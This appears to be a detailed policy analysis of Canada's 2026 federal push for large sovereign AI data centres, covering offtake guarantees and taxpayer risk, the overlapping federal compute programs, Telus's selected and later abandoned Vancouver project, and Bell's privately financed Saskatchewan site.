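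The arrangement most useful to start-ups is also the riskiest for the government. A backstop costs the government less when prices fall, but it requires start-ups to sign long contracts, which they have trouble doing.

Either way, the guarantee would cover only a fifth of the data centre's capacity. A lender would still want reliable tenants for the other 80 MW, and the most likely candidates are the large foreign companies that developers already prefer. This kind of federal help could get Canadian start-ups into a data centre without changing who its main customers are.

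At the same price, capacity on the scale of the budget pledge (500 MW) would cost $5 billion a year, or $25 billion over five years. The government could lose up to that full amount if it guaranteed all the capacity. If a quarter of the demand disappeared and that capacity stayed empty, the government would lose $1.25 billion a year, and two such years would cost more than the $2 billion compute strategy. Reselling the unused capacity at half price would cut the loss to $625 million a year.

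### The risks to taxpayers

This kind of guarantee is riskier for chips than for a bridge or a power line. Nvidia and its competitors keep releasing GPUs that do more work per dollar and per kilowatt, so the rent on older ones tends to fall. If it fell by 25 per cent a year, a GPU that initially rented for $2.30 an hour would bring in about 73 cents in the fifth year. At that rent, reselling the empty 5 MW in the example would earn about $16 million of the missing $50 million. The government could lower this risk by guaranteeing only the rent on the building, which keeps its value much longer, but few start-ups could then afford the $30 million of equipment needed per megawatt.

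The timing makes it worse, because the government would have to sign the guarantee before construction to help get it financed. If it signed in 2027 for a site that opened in 2029, a five-year agreement would run until 2034, and nobody knows what an hour of computing on a 2029 chip will be worth by then.

The best reply is that compute is scarce, so the government should easily resell any capacity the start-ups don't use. Compute is plainly scarce in late 2026, when start-ups report that they can't find capacity at any price, and it may stay scarce. The BCG report by Shandal and colleagues projects that the world's supply of compute for generative AI will grow from about 20 GW to almost 120 GW by 2030, but that up to 15 per cent of demand could still go unmet.

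But if 120 GW is 85 per cent of forecast demand, then forecast demand is about 141 GW, and the shortage would disappear if actual demand were 15 per cent lower. If it were 25 per cent lower, there would be about 14 GW too much capacity, which is ten times the capacity of all the data centres Canada had in 2025. A 25 per cent error would not be unusual for a forecast of sixfold growth in a few years. Start-ups would also be most likely to abandon their reservations during a glut, because they could rent the same chips elsewhere for less, and the government would then have to look for new customers while there was too much capacity.

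A full backstop also gives a developer little reason to check whether a start-up can pay, or to work hard at replacing one that can't. A start-up that can leave without penalty has reason to reserve more capacity than it needs. The usual remedy is to make everyone keep some of the risk. If the government covered only 80 per cent of the developer's loss in the example, it would pay $20 million a year instead of $25 million when the developer resold the 5 MW at half price. The developer would bear the other $5 million a year, which would give it a reason to seek a better price. Ottawa could also charge a fee for the guarantee, as an insurer would, or pay less each year as the chips age. Each of these makes the deal less attractive to lenders, and if the government goes too far, the guarantee will no longer persuade them to lend.

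A backstop is politically dangerous because it looks free. The government pays nothing when it signs and may record no expense until losses become likely. A minister who would struggle to get $500 million for a grant might find it easy to guarantee $5 billion. Parliament can only judge the risk if the government publishes the maximum it could owe and how much it expects to pay.

Solomon acknowledged the risk at the Telus announcement. "We shouldn't sugar-coat it," he said, according to meadowlakeNOW, adding that the government would "take on an element of risk" and that Canada had to bet on its own innovation. He was defending the project in general, since no federal guarantee for Telus had been disclosed at that point. The argument is reasonable, but it would apply equally to a bad deal.

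His critics object to the support itself as well as its terms. The Conservatives' Ben Lobb said that data centres don't need "government involvement or tax dollars". Avi Lewis, the leader of the New Democratic Party, wanted the country to build affordable homes, public grocery stores and a clean electricity grid instead of "massive corporate AI data centres", according to BetaKit's *Steel, concrete, and code*. Lewis's objection applies less to a guarantee than to a grant, since a guarantee takes no money away from housing if the government never has to honour it, but the objection applies in full if the start-ups fail.

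Unlike a private guarantor, the government uses a lot of computing itself. If it bought compute through an offtake agreement and the start-ups disappeared, it could move some of its own work onto the machines and lose less than the example suggests. This only helps if departments have suitable work ready, because a department that takes three years to leave Amazon's cloud will not fill 2,500 idle GPUs in a month.

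### Earlier guarantees for carbon capture and mining

BetaKit notes that the federal government has used similar tools to help start carbon capture and mining projects. In December 2023 the Canada Growth Fund, a federal investment fund, agreed to buy carbon credits from Entropy, an Alberta company that captures carbon dioxide from natural gas equipment. For Entropy's first project under the deal, the fund committed to buying up to 185,000 tonnes of credits a year for 15 years, at an initial price of $86.50 per tonne. That is about $16 million a year, less than a tenth of what the 20 MW in the example would cost.

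Entropy faced much the same financing problem. It could earn money from its credits only if polluters had to pay for their emissions, and lenders worried that a later government would weaken or abolish the carbon price. Once a federal fund had promised to buy the credits, Entropy could borrow and build. The fund also agreed to invest $200 million in the company, so taxpayers could gain if it did well. The government could ask a data centre developer for something similar, such as shares or a portion of the profits above a certain level.

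However, the federal government was unusually well suited to bear the carbon risk because it has considerable influence over it. Federal policy affects the value of carbon credits, and promising to buy them gives the government another reason to keep the carbon price up. It has no such influence over the price of compute, which depends on Nvidia's next chip and how much capacity American companies build.

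In mining, the government announced in October 2025 that it would buy graphite from Nouveau Monde Graphite and scandium, a metal that strengthens aluminium, from Rio Tinto, both produced in Quebec. Lenders to mines, like lenders to data centres, want to see buyers before construction starts. The government can store graphite that nobody needs this year and sell it later, but it can't store unused GPU hours, so every hour that the start-ups don't use and nobody else rents is a complete loss.

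## How does the call differ from other public AI computing programmes?

Ottawa has promised about $2.8 billion for AI computing since 2024, and none of it is earmarked for the data centres in the January call. The programs are easy to confuse because ISED runs the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, the AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program and the call for "sovereign, large-scale AI data centres", and Solomon speaks for all three. The Canadian Press story about Telus linked the call to the $2 billion compute strategy. The call could as easily be linked to the $925.6 million for public AI infrastructure in the 2025 budget.

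### The $2 billion and the $925.6 million

The $2 billion dates from the 2024 budget. That December, the Government of Canada's *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity* (2024) divided it into up to $700 million for private data centres, up to $1 billion for public computing and up to $300 million to subsidise small companies' computing bills. ISED's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research (SRSR)* (2025), a briefing for Solomon, splits the $1 billion into $705 million for a public supercomputer, $95 million for a secure facility for sensitive work and $200 million for short-term needs, mainly expanding existing research machines.

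These sums use up the whole $2 billion, which is consistent with an ISED spokesperson's statement to BetaKit in January 2026 that the money would not go to projects from the call.

The $925.6 million in the 2025 budget is also for public infrastructure. In the same briefing, ISED describes it as money for "public and private research" and mentions the MOUs with data centre developers separately. ISED also notes that the $925.6 million includes $800 million "already provisioned", the same amount that the supercomputer and the secure facility were due to receive from the $2 billion ($705 million + $95 million). Both budgets therefore very likely include the same $800 million, and only $125.6 million was new. Adding the headline figures gives $2.93 billion, but the total after the 2025 budget was about $2.13 billion. Another $700 million, added in June 2026 for small companies' computing bills,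 brought it to $2.83 billion.

A developer that answered the call could still receive some of this money if ISED referred its proposal to the AI Compute Challenge, which is part of the $2 billion strategy. This is consistent with the spokesperson's statement if the spokesperson meant only that being selected under the call does not come with any of the $2 billion.

| Program | Federal money | Who receives it | Who uses the compute |
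|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 call | None attached | Selected developers get an MOU | A "broad spectrum" of Canadian clients |
| AI Compute Challenge | Up to $700 million | Companies and consortia that build private data centres | Mainly Canadian AI companies |
| AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program (SCIP) | About $890 million over seven fiscal years | A university, college or not-for-profit, alone or leading a consortium | Researchers, and companies doing research and development |
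| Secure computing facility | $95 million | Shared Services Canada and the National Research Council, two federal bodies | Government and industry, including for national security research |
| Short-term public computing | Up to $200 million | Mainly existing public research facilities | Mainly researchers |
| AI Compute Access Fund | $1 billion, up from $300 million | Companies with fewer than 500 employees | The same companies |

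### The AI Compute Challenge

The AI Compute Challenge is the program most similar to the January call, since both are for commercial data centres in Canada. ISED asks for "ambitious, large-scale projects" on the program's web page, *AI Compute Challenge*, but sets no minimum number of megawatts. It accepts applications continuously and gives priority to projects that are ready to build. It will also consider funding the development of Canadian chips, servers and networking hardware.

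Companies apply to the Challenge through the Strategic Response Fund, so the AI infrastructure money that Hemmadi found in that fund is probably for the Challenge. The $240 million for Cohere's computing came from the same $2 billion strategy.

ISED was more explicit about customers here than in January. It says it will favour projects that allocate "substantial compute capacity at competitive rates" to Canadian firms. It doesn't define "substantial" or "competitive", but applicants at least know they have to offer something on both capacity and price. The January form had no direct question about either.

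The Challenge's $700 million is small compared with the cost of the data centres sought in the call. At Brookfield's estimate of $40 million per megawatt, a 100 MW site costs $4 billion, and the entire Challenge would cover 17.5 per cent of it. If ISED paid a quarter of the cost of every project it supported, it could help build about 70 MW in total. This may be part of the reason the government used MOUs for the largest sites and later discussed guarantees, since its grants were too small to give it much influence over them.

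### The public supercomputer

SCIP will pay for one large machine that researchers share. The Government of Canada opened the competition to build it on April 15, 2026, with the news release *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026), and closed it on June 1. The competition was only for the organisation that will build and run the machine. ISED will have a separate organisation help people use it through training, user support and data services.

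ISED's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* offers the builder about $890 million over seven fiscal years, starting in 2026–27. That is about $185 million more than the $705 million in the December 2025 briefing. New budget money accounts for at most $125.6 million of the increase. The rest may come from the longer period, since the budget figure covers only five years. The funding depends on Parliament's approval.

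If the builder spent 15 per cent of the funding on operations, the usual limit under the program, it would have about $757 million left to build the supercomputer. At $40 million per megawatt, that pays for 19 MW, or about 9,500 GPUs. A builder that already had a suitable building, or that raised money from a province, could afford more, but ISED warned applicants about "significant price increases" for advanced GPUs. Either way, the country's main public AI supercomputer would probably be well under half the size of the smallest data centre eligible for the January call.

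ISED allows only Canadian post-secondary institutions and not-for-profit organisations to lead a SCIP application, though companies can join a consortium as partners. A law firm's summary on Mondaq suggests this could suit universities that need industry expertise, and lists the January call as a separate initiative.

ISED says the restriction is meant to uphold SCIP's sovereignty requirements. The connection isn't obvious, because a Canadian-owned company is as Canadian as a university. A better reason might be that a foreign firm can buy shares in a company but not in a university. In the January call, ISED asked who owned each company at the time, but that ownership could change within five years.

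SCIP also has rules about control that the call lacked. Besides owning the core equipment or controlling it by contract, Canadian organisations must decide who uses it and for what. They need technical staff who can make those decisions properly, and the right to inspect suppliers' proprietary code under a confidentiality agreement. An applicant must trace the ownership of its site to the ultimate controller and disclose any foreign interest in it.

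The program guide is inconsistent about how strictly applicants must guard against foreign control. In its definition of sovereign compute, ISED asks for safeguards that "limit instances" in which a foreign party could unilaterally restrict use of the machine, but in the application instructions it asks for safeguards to ensure that a foreign party "cannot" do so. The legal analysis on Mondaq relies on the first wording and concludes that the program has some flexibility. Complete protection may be unrealistic for a machine that will almost certainly depend on foreign chips and software.

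The supercomputer program is for research, but companies will be able to use the machine for research and development. The builder has to reserve part of the machine's capacity for industry, and ISED suggested charging for confidential commercial work and spending the revenue on maintenance and new hardware. A start-up might train a model there and then need somewhere else to run it for thousands of paying customers, which the January call's data centres could do.

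ISED wants the machine to provide significant service about 18 months after it signs an agreement with the builder. Even if it had signed on the day applications closed, the target would be December 2027. The funding period ends in March 2033, so the machine would have at most a little over five funded years of service, and any delay in signing would shorten that.

### The AI Compute Access Fund

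The Access Fund builds nothing. It pays part of the bill when a small or medium-sized company rents compute in the cloud. The government began with $300 million, and BetaKit reports that demand soon far exceeded it. The June 2026 AI strategy added $700 million, for a total of $1 billion. (That this equals the size of the AI Compute Challenge seems to be a coincidence. ISED was still offering the Challenge's $700 million that month.)

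Despite the demand, the money has gone out slowly. The first round of applications closed in July 2025. The government announced $66 million for 44 companies in May 2026 and more than $52 million for another 45 on November 26, 2026. Sixteen months after the deadline, it had announced about $118 million for 89 companies, or 39 per cent of the original $300 million, even though ISED may not have had enough money for all the applicants it expected to approve.

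The average award is about $1.3 million. At the earlier hypothetical price of $10 million per megawatt per year, this would help a company rent 30 to 45 GPUs around the clock for three years, depending on the subsidy rate. For comparison, a 100 MW data centre holds about 50,000 GPUs.

Companies qualify if they have fewer than 500 employees and either earn revenue or have completed a Series A, usually a start-up's first large round of venture capital. Their compute costs must be between $100,000 and $5 million. Under the first-round terms in ISED's *AI Compute Access Fund*, a strong project without significant public benefits could receive repayable funding, and ISED could waive repayment for other projects that met agreed milestones.

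On November 26, the government also changed the rates. It had been paying two-thirds of the cost of Canadian cloud services and half the cost of others. It will now pay up to 80 per cent if the provider is sovereign and Canadian-owned, and still up to 50 per cent if not. For a bill of $1 million, the maximum subsidies are:

| Provider | Government pays | Company pays |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian, under the old rate | $667,000 | $333,000 |
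| Sovereign, under the new rate | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Other, under either rate | $500,000 | $500,000 |

The customer of a sovereign provider pays 40 per cent less than before, and the change also lets these providers charge more. A company that rents $1 million of compute from Amazon pays $500,000, and the government pays the rest. The company would pay the same $500,000 on a $2.5 million bill from a sovereign provider, with the government paying the other $2 million. A sovereign provider can therefore charge up to two and a half times as much as a foreign competitor without costing the customer more, compared with one and a half times under the old rate.

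Providers could therefore capture some of the subsidy by raising prices, especially while compute is scarce. Competition among Canadian providers and the $5 million ceiling on project costs would limit this, and ISED could refuse to treat an inflated bill as an eligible cost. The government may still be willing to pay a premium, because it wants the fund to do more than help start-ups. Solomon said steering companies towards Canadian providers was "helping create the demand that supports investment" in Canadian-owned infrastructure.

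Money from the compute strategy could reach the January call's projects indirectly. If a selected developer sells cloud computing and counts as a sovereign provider, federal money could cover up to 80% of what its small customers pay it. If the developer only rents out space, the money could reach it through tenants that are Canadian-owned cloud companies.

The effect would be modest. The fund has about $882 million left, which at the 80 per cent rate would support $1.1 billion of compute. That is enough to rent 37 MW across the whole country for three years at the price in the example, or about a third of the capacity of one minimum-size data centre. Lenders would still want guarantees of the kind promised in the 2026 budget.

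Applicants in the current round also need a compute contract before they apply. This is a reasonable check that the project is real, but it excludes start-ups that have the money for compute and can't find a supplier. The round is open only to health and life sciences companies, and applications are due by January 4, 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Canadian govt boosts investment in AI Compute Access Fund*.

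### The June 2026 AI strategy

The national AI strategy put the data centres and the other programs under one plan. Its fourth of six pillars is "Building the Canadian Sovereign AI Foundation". In an April preview of the pillars, summarised on Mondaq, the government said that under this pillar it would develop sovereign compute "at scale" and under Canadian governance, while training and attracting more AI researchers.

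The most useful additions for developers were the 5.5 GW forecast of commercial demand and the condition of Canadian control, neither of which was in the January form. A company that applied in February had to wait four months to learn how much capacity the government thought the country needed.

The strategy also included a good deal of money, but little of it was for data centres. iPhone in Canada's *Behind Ottawa's New $2.9 Billion AI Bet* (2026) lists $500 million each for a fund to invest in Canadian technology companies, for regional AI programs and for a program to finance smaller businesses' technology purchases, plus $130 million for the national AI institutes. The only computing money it lists is $700 million for the Access Fund, which goes to companies that buy compute. A data centre developer benefits only if those companies buy from it.

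### The European Union's gigafactories

The European Union started much as Canada did, then chose a different kind of support. In February 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced a plan to mobilise €20 billion (more than $30 billion) for "AI gigafactories". Each would have about 100,000 advanced AI chips. At 2 kW per chip, each would need 200 MW, twice the minimum in Canada's call. The Commission later said it wanted up to five of them.

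Like ISED, the Commission first asked companies what they wanted to build, without promising them anything. By June 2025 it had received 76 expressions of interest, covering 60 sites in 16 countries. ISED received more than twice as many proposals from a much smaller economy, though the Commission set a higher minimum size for sites.

In January 2026, EU member governments passed a law allowing the EU to pay up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing infrastructure, if the participating countries pay at least as much. Public money could cover about a third of the cost, with private investors providing most of the rest. The vote made possible a formal competition that the Commission had first planned for late 2025.

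If Canada made the same offer for a single 100 MW site costing $4 billion, the 17 per cent share would be $680 million, nearly all the money in the AI Compute Challenge. Provinces or another federal program would have to match that amount. Supporting several sites this way would require a much larger budget. Guarantees would let Canada support more capacity with less money up front.

The European approach is more transparent than Canada's case-by-case talks because bidders and taxpayers can see the maximum funding in advance. But like the loans and equity in Trudeau's abandoned plan, it helps pay for a data centre without bringing in customers.

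## Who applied, and which projects have been chosen?

Solomon announced in Vancouver on May 11, 2026, that the call had attracted 160 proposals and that a Telus project in British Columbia was the first to advance. By mid-November, Telus had left two of the project's three sites. No second selection had been reported by early December.

### The 160 proposals

If every proposal had met the 100 MW minimum, they would have totalled at least 16 GW. That is eleven times the capacity of all Canada's data centres in 2025, and almost three times the 5.5 GW that the government expects commercial users to need by 2030. At Brookfield's figure of $40 million per megawatt, building 16 GW would cost $640 billion.

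Most of these data centres will therefore not be built, whatever ISED does. Some were probably too small for the call, since ISED had offered to refer such projects elsewhere, and some may have relied on the same land or share of a province's electricity. Applying also took little effort, since ISED required no evidence at that stage. The total is a better measure of how many companies wanted federal help than of how many had a site ready to build on.

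ISED did not list the applicants on its page for the call. The application forms are subject to the Access to Information Act, which lets people in Canada request federal records. A request might produce a list of names, but departments must withhold companies' trade secrets and confidential financial information, so the most useful parts of the forms would probably stay private.

A developer's public plans don't show that it applied. In September 2026, Friesen (2026) reported in *Bell's Saskatchewan AI expansion rests on a memorandum* that Bell's plan to grow its site from 300 MW to 1.2 GW still needed customers, power and approvals. That memorandum may not be one of ISED's, since developers also sign memoranda with provinces, utilities and prospective customers. The government has not announced Bell as a selected proponent.

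### Telus's three sites

Telus was fairly new to selling AI compute when the government picked its project. Its first AI data centre, in Rimouski, Quebec, opened in September 2025. Hemmadi reports that Telus started there with 500 GPUs, and the company said in May that the site had sold out. Telus buys the chips itself and sells computing time on them, whereas Bell rents its new AI data centres to companies such as CoreWeave. This may have helped Telus's application, since ISED had asked applicants whether they would own their GPUs and which clients they would serve.

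In British Columbia, Telus wanted to expand one data centre and develop two more with Westbank. BetaKit gives the power and the number of GPUs for each site, and the opening dates below are the ones Telus gave in May:

| Site | Building | Power | GPUs | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamloops, in the province's interior | Expansion of an existing data centre | 25 MW | 12,500 | Late 2026 |
| Mount Pleasant, Vancouver | Conversion of a six-storey office building, known as M3 | 26 MW | 13,000 | End of 2026, growing through 2028 |
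| 150 West Georgia Street, downtown Vancouver | New ten-storey building beside the BC Place stadium | Up to 100 MW | More than 50,000 | 2029 |

Hemmadi wrote that Mount Pleasant would open in late 2027, a year later than the date Telus gave. The downtown site already had the municipal approval it needed, according to Telus documents that BetaKit saw. Mount Pleasant still needed rezoning.

ISED asked for more than 100 MW, and none of the three sites is that large by itself. The downtown building, the largest, would have had at most 100 MW. The project qualifies only if the sites are counted together, at 151 MW. Even then, it could not have passed the threshold before 2029, because the other two sites, Kamloops and Mount Pleasant, total only 51 MW. By advancing the project, ISED showed that an applicant could combine several sites and include phases that were years away, which its call page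 had left open.

Three sites are less useful to some customers than one site of the same total size. Kamloops is about 350 km from Vancouver by road, so it would be awkward to train a single very large model across the three sites. The distance would matter much less to a start-up renting a few hundred chips.

The GPU figures for the three sites add up to about 75,500, but TELUS put the total at "more than 60,000". Both can technically be true, though a company planning 75,500 GPUs would normally advertise 75,000.

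Telus may have left Kamloops out of its total. The two Vancouver sites add up to 63,000 GPUs, and *Telus pulls out of two planned Vancouver AI data centres* (Galea and Castaldo, 2026), a Globe and Mail article, gives the same number for them. However, Telus said its total was for the "three-site cluster".

It's also possible that someone calculated the site figures by dividing the power by 2 kW per GPU, which gives exactly 12,500, 13,000 and 50,000. If Telus expected its later chips to draw 2.5 kW each, 151 MW would run about 60,000 of them. The lower total is safer to use because Telus published it under its own name.

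Galea and Castaldo also write that the two Vancouver sites would draw up to 163 MW, compared with 126 MW in the table. The higher figure might include cooling and electrical losses, while the lower one covers only the computers. That would imply a PUE of about 1.3, which is plausible.

### Did Telus and the government sign an MOU?

In its May 11 news release, the Government of Canada wrote that it and Telus were "advancing work" and called the project "proposed". It did not mention a signed MOU, and described MOUs only in general terms, as its way of engaging with the most promising proposals. Telus wrote that the parties were still working on "the details of this collaboration". Hemmadi noted that day that the government and Telus had not announced a final deal.

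But Galea and Castaldo write that Solomon and Darren Entwistle, then the chief executive of Telus, said in May that they had signed an MOU. In November, a spokesperson for Solomon's office told the reporters that the MOU was a framework for exploring more compute capacity. Since the spokesperson described the agreement, Telus and the government very probably did sign one.

The careful wording in May is consistent with this. Galea and Castaldo add that the terms were not final, so the government and Telus still had to agree on what the support would be, how much it would be worth and what Telus would owe in return. Being selected did not guarantee support, since ISED had said on its call page that it would "select projects for future consideration".

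Telus had a minister's public endorsement and probably a non-binding MOU, but no federal money or guarantee, so headlines that called the data centres "government-backed" were overstated.

### The $9 billion claim

Telus described the project's expected $9 billion value in two ways in the same news release. Entwistle spoke of "injecting $9 billion into the Canadian economy", while elsewhere the company expected about $9 billion in "economic value to British Columbia" once the sites were at full scale. It did not explain there how it calculated the figure, how many years it covered, or whether it subtracted the cost of imported equipment.

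At Brookfield's prices, building and equipping 151 MW would cost about $6 billion, including $4.5 billion for computing equipment, most of it from foreign suppliers. If Telus counted this spending, much of the "injection" would leave the country straight away. Alternatively, Telus may have counted sales. At the hypothetical price used earlier, $10 million per megawatt per year, the three sites would earn $1.5 billion a year when full, or $9 billion in six years. Without a method, nobody can tell which of these, if either, Telus counted.

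BetaKit reports that Telus's plans would create 1,000 jobs during construction and development, and 525 permanent ones. Telus wrote that there would be more than 1,000 construction jobs and "hundreds" of operating roles. It is unclear whether 1,000 people would be working at once or whether that is the total hired over several years.

The permanent jobs come to about 3.5 per megawatt. If each paid $150,000 a year, a generous assumption, the wages would total $79 million a year, or $1.6 billion over 20 years. Jobs at the sites can therefore account for only a small part of the $9 billion. The stronger economic argument for a data centre is what its customers can do with the compute, which is much harder to estimate in advance.

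### Telus leaves the Vancouver sites

Entwistle retired at the end of June, and Victor Dodig, a former head of the bank CIBC, took over. Over the summer, hundreds of people protested against the Vancouver data centres, citing the environment, housing and the effect on the community. (The federal New Democrats had already called for a pause on new AI data centres.) The city council then put off its decision on the Mount Pleasant rezoning until after the October municipal election.

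On November 14, Daily Hive's *Telus no longer a partner in Westbank's two Vancouver AI data centre projects* first reported that Telus had left both Vancouver sites, and the two companies confirmed it. Telus gave no reason. An anonymous source told Galea and Castaldo that Telus had reconsidered because of a lack of local support but was still open to opportunities at the sites.

Local opposition is a good explanation for leaving Mount Pleasant, where the council could still refuse the rezoning. It is a weaker explanation for leaving the downtown site, which had most of the planned capacity and, according to Telus, was already approved. But the protests could have raised the cost of building there, because a city councillor had proposed independent environmental assessments and possible fees for data centres.

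Telus's finances probably contributed to its withdrawal too. Riehl (2026), in *Telus pulls out of two government-backed AI data centres in Vancouver*, reports that the company had mounting debt and that its shares had lost nearly a quarter of their value that year. At Brookfield's estimate of more than $30 million per megawatt, the computing equipment for the two Vancouver sites would have cost Telus at least $3.8 billion, and the chips would have started losing value as soon as they arrived. Dodig was already selling assets and had cut the dividend. He told analysts that Telus was looking at data centre "shells", buildings with secured power but no computers, which would leave someone else to buy the chips.

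Telus is keeping Kamloops and now plans to bring it to 20 MW by the end of 2028. The May plan was for 25 MW, but Telus had not given a date for reaching it, so the new figure may not be a cut. At 2 kW per GPU, 20 MW would run about 10,000 GPUs. Daily Hive reports that Telus is also considering other partners and locations in British Columbia and is still aligning its plans with the federal program.

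Westbank says it will build both Vancouver data centres anyway. A spokesperson told BetaKit that the company had already chosen new partners, who are Canadian and "will meet sovereignty requirements", but did not name them. Westbank may have trouble of its own, since Daily Hive has reported that a court appointed a receiver for another of its sites in downtown Vancouver. Any lender or partner would ask about the receivership, though it doesn't mean the data centres are in danger.

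Westbank's two sites would still qualify for the call, with 126 MW between them. If the council rejected Mount Pleasant, the downtown building alone, with "up to" 100 MW, would fall just short. Mount Pleasant was still waiting for rezoning in mid-November, so it has almost certainly missed its planned opening at the end of 2026. It is also unclear who will keep the 85 MW that Telus had secured from BC Hydro for the three sites, since Kamloops needs less than a third of it.

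It is also unclear whether Westbank will remain in the federal program. The MOU that Galea and Castaldo describe was between the government and Telus. New partners would change the answers to several of ISED's most important questions, including who owns the project, who buys the chips and who operates them. When reporters asked Solomon's office about the withdrawal, it referred them to Telus.

ISED had said it would prefer projects with "a clear path to completion". When it advanced the Telus project, Telus had secured 85 of the 151 MW it needed, and one of the three sites lacked zoning. The other applicants may have been even less ready, or ISED may have cared more about Telus being a Canadian company that would own its chips. Without published scores, outsiders can't tell which. The government had not committed any money when Telus left, so it avoided a financial loss.

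### The pace of selection

ISED announced its first project 12 weeks after the deadline, which is fast for 160 proposals of up to 8,000 words each. Almost seven months later, it had not announced any others.

The government never published a schedule, so it cannot really be behind one. In May, it said its aim in the 2025 budget was to find "a limited number" of projects, without giving a number or a date, and one project out of 160 fits that description. It may also be in private talks about others. Solomon called the Telus project "the first one we are announcing publicly", and the government wrote in its news release that it was engaging with "proponents of promising projects".

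The 2026 budget's pledge of 500 MW is a better measure of how much remains to be done. The pledge doesn't depend on the January call, but the call is the government's main search for sites of this size. Telus's original plan would have supplied up to 30 per cent of the pledge. The 20 MW it still plans at Kamloops would supply 4 per cent at the end of 2028, and only if all of it went to Canadian AI companies. Galea and Castaldo report that Meta is already building a $13 billion data centre campus in Alberta.

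## Would large AI data centres be built in Canada without federal help?

At least some large AI data centres would be built without federal help. On March 16, 2026, a month after the call closed and eight weeks before Ottawa announced its first selection, Bell said it would build a 300 MW AI data centre in Sherwood, a rural municipality just outside Regina, Saskatchewan. It had already rented out the whole site, and crews were clearing the ground by May. But both tenants are American, so the project is weaker evidence that Canadian companies will get to use such data centres.

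### How Bell is paying for the Regina data centre

Bell expects to spend $1.7 billion on its Saskatchewan data centre, about $1.3 billion of it in 2026. It will pay with debt and cash on hand, according to Cartt.ca's *Bell AI Fabric to build new 300 MW data centre in Saskatchewan*. The money covers the buildings, power and cooling, but not the chips.

The tenants will bring those. Cerebras, a California chipmaker that also sells computing time on its own chips, will take about 160 MW. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia GPUs, will take the other 140 MW. Bell plans to open the first of four data halls in the first half of 2027 and the rest by the end of that year. Bell's chief executive, Mirko Bibic, described the approach to Hemmadi (2026) in *Bell goes even bigger on AI with a huge Saskatchewan data centre*: "Build when we have a contract, not 'build and they will come.'"

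In May, Bell's parent company, BCE (2026), told investors what it expects the site to earn each year once it is full:

- about $500 million in revenue;
- about $400 million in adjusted EBITDA, or earnings before interest, tax and the writing down of assets;
- more than $250 million in free cash flow, the cash left after the bills and capital spending.

It put the rate of return at about 20 per cent a year. The revenue works out to $1.7 million per megawatt, a sixth of the $10 million in the earlier hypothetical, because Bell rents out space and power while its tenants sell the compute.

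A signed lease makes that income predictable enough to borrow against. In August, BCE (2026) said that tenants would pay about $400 million early, in setup fees and prepayments, and that it had already received just under $100 million of this. Bell has to fund the remaining $1.3 billion. At $250 million a year, it would recover this in a little over five years, or in just under seven if the prepayments are deducted from later rent.

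The leases probably run longer than that. *Inside Bell's all-Canadian plan to power the country's AI future* (Hemmadi, 2026) cites a securities filing in which Cerebras disclosed a ten-year Canadian data centre lease worth US$2.2 billion. Bell would not comment on it, but Cerebras signed the lease in the month of the Regina announcement, and the price of about $300 million a year in Canadian dollars, or $1.9 million per megawatt, is close to Bell's average for the site. If this is the Regina lease, one tenant has promised about $3 billion towards a project that costs Bell $1.7 billion.

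The arrangement also keeps the riskiest asset, the tenants' hardware, off Bell's books. That hardware will cost about $10 billion, six times what Bell is spending. If a better chip makes it obsolete, Cerebras and CoreWeave take the loss and still owe rent. According to Quartr's *BCE (BCE) Status update summary* (2026), the tenants cannot cancel their contracts, and Bell passes the cost of power on to them.

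Bell still depends on the tenants staying in business, and neither is as financially secure as Microsoft. CoreWeave's shares have swung on fears of an AI bubble, and Groq, the main tenant at Bell's first AI data centre, effectively sold itself to Nvidia in December 2025. If CoreWeave failed, Bell would have to rent out 140 MW again, which should be manageable while power is scarce.

A smaller developer might not be able to do the same. BCE had $4.6 billion in cash and available credit at the end of June, so it didn't need a bank to lend against this one project. A company without those resources would need project finance, and its lenders might reject tenants that Bell was willing to accept.

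### The province's contribution

"There's no public money allocated to this," Bibic said in BNN Bloomberg's *Bell plans $1.7B AI data centre in Saskatchewan* (2026). BCE owns BNN Bloomberg, so the interview is good evidence of Bell's position but doesn't independently confirm his claim. On its project web page, Bell makes the narrower claim that it has not requested or received provincial or municipal subsidies. The page doesn't mention federal subsidies, though Ottawa has not announced any for the site.

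Three companies owned by the province are helping, however. According to the Government of Saskatchewan's *Saskatchewan Welcomes Historic Investment, New Jobs and Partnerships* (2026), SaskPower is connecting the site to the grid, SaskTel will link it to Bell's national fibre network, and SaskEnergy would build a high-pressure gas pipeline and a meter station for generators that cover peak demand and outages.

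These would be ordinary services to a large customer if Bell paid their full cost. Bell says it will pay for its own utility connections and road upgrades. But Ben Beveridge, a Saskatchewan consultant, points out in Policy Options that the public doesn't know what Bell will pay for power or what the provincial infrastructure will cost to build. Running at 300 MW all year, the data centre would use 2.6 billion kilowatt-hours, so a discount of one cent per kilowatt-hour would be worth $26 million a year.

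Access to the power is valuable even at full price. The data centre's 300 MW equals about a tenth of current demand on SaskPower's grid, and Beveridge writes that Bibic confirmed available power was the main reason for choosing Saskatchewan. Vince Valentini, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, told Hemmadi that provinces and their utilities may favour Canadian companies over foreign cloud giants when they allocate power. If so, being Canadian helped Bell get power, and that help came from the province rather than from Ottawa.

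### The plan for 1.2 GW

On September 14, 2026, Bell and Saskatchewan announced a plan to add up to 900 MW of AI data centre capacity, for a total of 1.2 GW and more than $50 billion of investment. Premier Scott Moe announced it beside Prime Minister Carney at an event in Toronto (Karadeglija, 2026, *Bell AI data centre expansion in Sask. announced at investment summit*). But the agreement behind the plan is a non-binding MOU between Bell and the province, not one of the federal MOUs offered under the January call.

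The expansion is much less certain than the first 300 MW. Bell (2026) said it would build in phases as it signed customers, and only with the necessary permits, approvals and environmental assessments. It says on its web page that the expansion is not a done deal. The expansion would also need new gas-fired generation, which Bell and a partner plan to fund elsewhere in Saskatchewan, off the provincial grid. They have not yet settled the location or the pipeline route.

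Only a quarter of the 1.2 GW is good evidence of what the market will build. The rest shows that Bell thinks it could find more tenants.

The costs in the two announcements also aren't directly comparable. The $50 billion is for "the full 1.2 GW campus", including the part already under construction, according to Bell's web page. It also includes the tenants' computers and the power generation, according to the September news release. Dividing it by only the 900 MW of new capacity gives $56 million per megawatt, about ten times the $5.7 million per megawatt from dividing $1.7 billion by 300 MW.

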